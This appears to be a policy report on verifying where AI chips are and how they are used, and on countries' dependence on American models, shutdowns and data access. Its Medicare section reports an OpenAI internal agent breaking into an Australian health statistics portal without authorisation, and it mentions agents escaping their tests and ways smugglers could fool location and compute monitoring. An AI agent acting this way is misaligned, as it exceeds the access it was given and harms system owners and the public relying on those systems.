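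Customer checks do not help if someone has secretly moved the chips. One proposal is to estimate a chip's distance from a trusted server at a known location. The server sends the chip a random number to sign, as in remote attestation, and measures how long the answer takes to arrive.

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres a millisecond. If a server sends a chip a message and gets the reply 10 milliseconds later, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip can't be more than 1,000 kilometres away. It is usually much closer than that, because real cables bend and network equipment adds delay. Someone trying to cheat can delay the reply but can't speed it up, so the method may fail to confirm that a chip is nearby when it is, but it should not make a distant chip appear nearby unless someone has copied the chip's key.

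How well a chip's response time can show that it is outside a country depends on how far the server is from that country. Hainan, China's southernmost province, is almost 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would need about 20 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. An answer in 10 milliseconds would rule out Hainan. Bangkok is less than 1,000 kilometres from the Chinese province of Yunnan, so a 10-millisecond answer to a server in Bangkok would not prove that the chip was outside China. A server in Abu Dhabi would have the same problem with Iran. Placing more servers closer to the data centres would make the location estimate more precise.

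The physics of verifying a chip's location is sound, and recent Nvidia chips already contain signing keys. In December 2025 Nvidia said it had built optional software that could help data-centre owners confirm where their chips were. But no public trial appears to have tested such a system against skilled smugglers across thousands of chips. A smuggler could extract a chip's key and leave a small device in Malaysia to respond in its place, or disconnect the chip. A chip that stops responding is at least a reason to investigate, though faults and maintenance would cause false alarms.

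Location checks also don't stop a Chinese developer in Shenzhen from renting chips in another country over the internet, because the chips are still where their owner says they are.

### The Chip Security Act and its opponents

The Chip Security Act, a bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would give the Commerce Department 180 days from passage to require location checks for the advanced chips whose export it controls. Companies would also have to report signs that someone had moved or tampered with a chip. The bill does not appear to have become law by early December 2026.

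American chip makers oppose mandatory on-chip security mechanisms. In the Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026), its president, John Neuffer, refused to support mandates for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms" and argued that they could undermine global trust in American chips. The association's members would bear the costs and might lose sales, so its judgement of feasibility is not neutral, but it is right that nobody has shown such mechanisms working on a large scale.

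The concern about trust also has some basis. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in its H20 chip, after American legislators called for tracking features. Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoors. A foreign ministry might reasonably worry that the United States could one day control a chip that sends it information.

This objection is much stronger against a remote off switch than against a location check. A switch would let a hostile government or a hacker shut down a hospital's computers, whereas answering a timing request reveals roughly where a chip is and little else. Legislators could reduce the concern by keeping the two separate in law, publishing the software for inspection and letting an independent body run the servers. Six months would be very little time to do this well on chips already in use.

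### Inspecting the data centre

Inspectors can look for missing chips by checking a random sample. Suppose a data centre has bought 10,000 chips and secretly sold 500, or 5%. If inspectors choose 60 serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips, the chance that all 60 are present is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%, so they would find at least one missing about 95% of the time. If only 100 chips were gone, they would have to check about 300 to have the same chance of finding one missing.

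The calculation assumes that inspectors choose the sample themselves and that the operator can't fetch a missing chip from another site overnight. Surprise visits and simultaneous checks at several sites would help, but they would need the host government's consent and more staff than BIS usually has abroad. In the UAE, for example, BIS relies on a single export-control officer.

Checking electricity records is cheaper. An H100 uses roughly 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the power for the server and cooling, so 10,000 of them under heavy load need about 15 megawatts. If a site claims to run 10,000 chips but never uses more than 5 megawatts, some of the chips are idle or missing. Malaysia plans to collect data on both chip imports and power use, which would allow this comparison if officials make it themselves or share the figures.

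Host countries have reasons to resist. A data-centre operator that follows the November rule has to give its American supplier information about its customers, which the supplier may pass to the US government. That could conflict with local privacy law or a promise of confidentiality, and is particularly awkward for a company such as G42, which offers foreign governments control over their own data. Officials in Singapore or Brazil may also resent being treated as a smuggling risk when an American cloud company in the same city is exempt. They are more likely to accept checks in return for faster licences than under threat of import restrictions.

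### Checking what a cluster computes

A data centre operator can learn a lot about a customer's work without reading any of it. Training a large model tends to keep thousands of chips busy together for weeks, with heavy traffic between them. Serving a model produces demand that rises and falls with its users, and most of the traffic goes in and out of the site. From these patterns, the operator can tell that someone is running a large training job, but not whether the model is for medicine or cyberattacks. A customer who knows what the operator is watching for could also disguise the patterns, though this would slow the work somewhat.

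This matters for the recommender system exclusion because a large social network trains its recommender on many chips, and its activity may look much like that of a company training a language model. If a customer used the chips for recommendations by day and language models at night, the data centre's operator might not notice, and BIS would have only the supplier's report to rely on.

Yonadav Shavit, then a computer scientist at Harvard, proposed a more exact method in 2023. While a model is training, the chips would occasionally record a fingerprint of its weights. The developer would keep its data, code and saved copies of the weights. An inspector could later choose a few stretches of the training run at random, repeat the calculations and check whether the results matched the recorded fingerprints. Repeating 1% of the run would take about 1% of the original computing power, and the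 inspector would probably catch a developer that had lied about a large part of the run, just as checking a sample of serial numbers can reveal missing chips.

This method could confirm how a declared model was trained. It would not reveal a second model trained on chips that recorded nothing, so inspectors would also need a reliable count of the chips. Two runs of the same training may differ slightly because of rounding, and a dishonest developer could exploit an inspector's tolerance for those differences. Developers would have to let someone examine their training data and code, perhaps inside a sealed computer that reports only whether the check succeeded. Researchers have tested parts of this method on small models, but no government is known to use it to supervise frontier training.

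BIS could try the more mature methods without waiting for Congress. It decides applications for the five countries case by case, so it could approve larger shipments for operators that accept location checks and surprise inspections, and learn from the results. This incentive would be weaker for approved buyers in the UAE, who already receive advanced chips without a licence.

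## What happens to countries that depend on American models and compute?

For most countries, the foreign host is the United States. Their ministries and companies send requests to American models, which usually run on American chips and often in an American company's cloud. Even the Gulf states that host large clusters need Washington's approval for the chips. A dependent country can lose a service overnight, or an American court can order a company to hand over the country's data. It can also suffer an accident caused by a model it never bought, as Australia did in 2026.

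### The June shutdown seen from abroad

The US government's letter of 12 June 2026 gave Anthropic about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules*, so foreign customers got no useful warning before Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went offline. The economic damage was probably small, because Fable 5 had been available for only three days and, according to IO+'s *Are we really going to miss Mythos and Fable?* (2026), probably no European company had yet built its business around it. If the letter had come a year later, it might have stopped a bank's or a hospital's systems.

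Organisations that wanted the models for cyber defence had more to lose. Many governments outside the United States and the EU institutions had struggled to get access to Mythos since April, according to a Politico report relayed by Antena 3's *După blocarea Mythos, Anthropic a oprit accesul la un nou model AI*. Anthropic announced wider access on 2 June, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI. Ten days later, the newest version was no longer available. US officials restored access for American organisations first, so a European power company had to wait until the officials withdrew the letter.

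American allies were not protected. According to the company statement in *Anthropic responds to Fable 5, Mythos 5 suspension* (Davison, 2026), Britain's AISI had tested Fable 5's safeguards before launch. The letter still covered British customers and, read literally, the British testers. European leaders met President Trump and Anthropic's chief executive at the G7 summit that month, but RUSI reports that they did not discuss the letter.

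A European Commission spokesman said the shutdown underlined Europe's need for technological sovereignty, which is a reasonable lesson. The episode suggests that US officials can cut off allies without considering them. It is much weaker evidence that Washington would cut them off deliberately, because American customers lost the models too and the restrictions lasted 18 days.

### Data that American companies hold

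The CLOUD Act of 2018 requires an American provider served with a valid warrant to hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever it stores the data. Congress passed the Act while the Supreme Court was considering Microsoft's refusal to give prosecutors emails it stored in Ireland.

Under the CLOUD Act, prosecutors normally have to show a judge probable cause before they can read the contents of messages, and the provider can challenge the order. But the Act's own ground for a challenge applies only if the customer is a foreigner living abroad and disclosure might break the law of a country that has a CLOUD Act agreement with the United States. Britain and Australia have such agreements. The EU began negotiating one in 2019 but does not appear to have concluded it, so a provider defending European data would have to ask the court to weigh European law on grounds outside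 the Act.

Suppose the Danish tax office uses an American model in a data centre in Copenhagen. Keeping the data in Denmark does not stop an American court from ordering the provider to produce it. If the tax office encrypts its stored files and keeps the key, the provider can hand over only unreadable files. Encryption doesn't work as well for questions sent to a model, because the model has to read a question to answer it. Questions are better protected by a contract that requires the provider to delete each one as soon as it is answered.

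In June 2025 Microsoft France's legal director told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee that American authorities would never obtain French citizens' data without France's consent. He added that this had never happened.

### How other governments get to see models

| | United Kingdom | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for access | Agreements with developers | The AI Act, which the Commission has been able to enforce against model developers since 2 August 2026 | Registration rules, intelligence law and Communist Party influence inside companies |
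| What officials can get | Models to test, sometimes before release and without safeguards | Documents and, if those are not enough, access for an evaluation | A security assessment before a public launch, and help with intelligence work |
| If a developer refuses | It faces no legal penalty | It risks a fine | The authorities can keep its service off the market |

AISI has published more detailed tests of frontier models than any other foreign government body, although developers could stop cooperating at any time. Its lack of regulatory power may even help it get access. RUSI notes that developers are reluctant to give access to the EU's AI Office because it is a regulator. Germany's National Security Council decided on 8 June to set up an institute similar to AISI, according to LawAI.

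The AI Office sent its first requests for information in August, on the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and on the 29th according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set of requests asked leading developers about security, outside testing and how they monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Companies can be fined for misleading answers, and the fine for poor safeguards can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. For a developer with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum fine for poor safeguards would be €1.2 billion.

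On 6 November the Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the agents that had broken out of their tests. Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, said the companies had reported incidents, but officials in Brussels lacked an overall picture and had learned of some incidents from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The Office's legal right to answers is of limited use when its officials don't know which incidents to ask about.

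*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers also dispute whether the AI Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market. A Commission official argued that the Act applies once a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The Commission can point out that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. A developer could reply that an escape is an accident, not a test or a sale. No court appears to have settled the point.

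China's officials have more direct control. Since August 2023, a company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public has usually had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. The James Madison Institute, an American free-market think tank, describes this as a veto over which AI products citizens can use and what content those products may produce. A 2017 law also requires organisations to cooperate with intelligence work, and Communist Party committees operate inside large companies. Officials could therefore probably see an unreleased model without a testing agreement. Outsiders can't easily tell how often they do this, or whether they look for dangerous abilities as carefully as they look for forbidden opinions.

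The White House's testing framework is still secret, so there is no public answer to Conner's question about whether it limits what American developers may show allied testers. There is probably no complete ban, because AISI reported in December on two OpenAI models that it had tested without safeguards. But OpenAI may have needed permission or held something back. Export law is the clearer danger to allied testing, because another letter like the one in June could stop it within hours.

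### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI assigned an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health institute, then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of official emails and messages, dates this to the early morning of 19 June, Australian time.

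The agent found that it could send instructions to the server through the public reporting page without a password. It read parts of the portal's program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* says the private files contained general Medicare data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

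Three months passed between the break-in and the day the prime minister's office heard about it.

| Period | Days | Who did not know | What might have shortened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 | OpenAI, which found the incident in a later review | Live monitoring of the agent |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 | The Australian government | A legal deadline for reporting |
| 10 to 19 September | 9 | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute | A staffed contact point for urgent reports |

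OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August and may have found it earlier. It eventually sent an email at 2.42 a.m. to an inbox where the public can report security flaws. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, saw the email almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, rated its impact "low" and took the portal offline that evening.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October and said the company had wanted to understand the facts before telling anyone (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, 2026). He agreed that Australia might never have discovered the break-in without OpenAI's email (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about similar incidents.

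### What is a foreign government owed?

At a minimum, a developer should promptly notify someone in government who can act on the information. It should also provide the agent's records, because otherwise the victim has to trust the company's account of what the agent took. Kwon's reason for waiting has some merit, since a company that reviews billions of runs could flood governments with false alarms. EU cybersecurity law deals with a similar problem by requiring important organisations to send a brief warning within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72. On that timetable, Canberra would have had the records in mid-August.

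Australia wants to make such duties compulsory. On 10 November its government accepted 18 recommendations from an official review. It plans a regulator that could penalise developers for failing to report incidents "rapidly" or refusing independent checks, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). It is also considering making it a crime to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a model from doing harm. But the recommendation on reporting is only to "consider" a time limit, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), and it has no start date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026).

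Enforcing laws will be harder than passing them. OpenAI kept the evidence in its own systems, and police had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Australia can pressure companies that sell there, but it has much less leverage over those that don't.

The American government may have obligations too. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate another state's rights. There is no sign that Washington knew about the Medicare incident in June. If it required developers to report incidents, it would know about the next one and could hardly justify not telling an ally. The United States and China have already discussed an emergency channel for serious AI incidents, though it was not yet working in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply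 chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

### Building national compute

A country with its own computing power and models is less exposed to a shutdown, though this would not have protected the Medicare portal. The computing power for everyday government work is affordable. Suppose 50,000 civil servants use a model, and 5% of them are waiting for an answer at any moment. Serving those 2,500 people at 50 tokens a second each takes 125,000 tokens a second. If a server with eight chips produces 10,000 tokens a second, 13 servers are enough, or 26 with a full reserve. Those 26 servers contain 208 chips, while a cluster for training a frontier model may need 100,000 or more.

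Some governments want to train models too. RUSI reports that a group including BAE Systems and Thales UK plans to help design Britain's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model". Solicitors Journal's *What Anthropic’s model shutdown means for AI law and contracts* (2026) reports that the European Commission has proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act, meant to ensure that the EU's access to important AI does not depend on foreign states.

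Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, argues that "digital sovereignty" encourages countries to pay for inefficient duplication, according to XYZ's *UE podpisała deklarację w sprawie przystąpienia do amerykańskiej inicjatywy Pax Silica*. He has an interest in selling American technology, but he is right about training. Ten countries with 10,000 chips each do not have a 100,000-chip cluster unless they connect their sites and agree on what to train.

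National compute also usually runs on American chips. Aleria, an Abu Dhabi company that sells sovereign AI, plans to install 3,000 Nvidia chips in Switzerland, The National reports. Swiss law would cover the building, but an Emirati company would own the business and the US government would control the supply of replacement chips. Aleria's chief executive distinguishes sovereignty from complete technological independence, which such projects probably can't honestly promise.

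### Open weights and better contracts

Some governments already build on open-weight models, which no supplier can withdraw. RUSI notes that Singapore's national programme builds on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and that Huawei markets DeepSeek to customers in Africa and Latin America. Running a Chinese model on local machines does not by itself send data to China, but the model may have political biases or hidden faults. A government that runs an open-weight model also has to secure and update the system itself, and the model will be some months behind the frontier.

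That delay matters more for finding software flaws before attackers do than for translating documents. In May, Australia told its agencies that they did not need the most advanced models to stay protected and should fix long-neglected basics first, according to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*. This is sound advice for an ordinary agency, but somebody in government probably needs early access. In October, several Australian government websites went down for urgent repairs after researchers used AI to find flaws in a popular programming language.

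Access to future open-weight models is less certain. American officials now raise security objections to open weights, and Leicht, in *Locked Down*, expects those objections to spread to public interfaces and less secure data centres.

Customers can also negotiate better contracts. Solicitors Journal advises lawyers to review the clauses on export controls, suspension and force majeure (events that excuse a party from performing). Suppose a German insurer pays €1 million a month for a model and loses it for 18 days. A refund for those days would be about €600,000, but if the contract excuses the supplier when a government intervenes, the insurer may get no compensation for the work it couldn't do. It could ask for a contract that includes a substitute model and help with moving its systems, at a higher price.

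No American supplier can lawfully promise to ignore an American order. Microsoft has promised its European customers that it would go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its services there. A lawsuit could help in a long dispute, but it would probably have achieved little in June, because the restrictions ended before a court was likely to rule.

### Pax Silica and the November pledge

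Pax Silica is an American-led initiative to secure the supply chains for AI, from minerals to data centres. It began in December 2025, and by June 2026 it had 24 member countries plus the EU and Taiwan, according to Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. The EU joined less than two weeks after the Anthropic shutdown. The initiative's commitments are not binding, so countries give up little by joining, but they also can't rely on those commitments. Critics quoted in infoLibre's *La Unión Europea se une a la Pax Silica* see it as a way for Washington to control the whole chain, including the customers.

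On 15 November the United States and nine partners, including Britain, Japan, India, Singapore and the UAE, signed the San Francisco Declaration, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) prints in full. They agreed that protecting sensitive technology and critical infrastructure is "a shared endeavor" and planned five working groups. Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign a week later, according to News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026), but there appears to be no confirmation that they did.

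The declaration is much clearer about guarding technology than about supplying it. The signatories recognise "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies" as important, but do not promise to keep a service running or to warn a partner of an incident. Four days after Singapore signed, the new US rule on advanced chips took effect, requiring a licence for most shipments to Singapore. The working groups could still agree to give notice before restrictions and to report accidents promptly, but they do not appear to have published any such terms.
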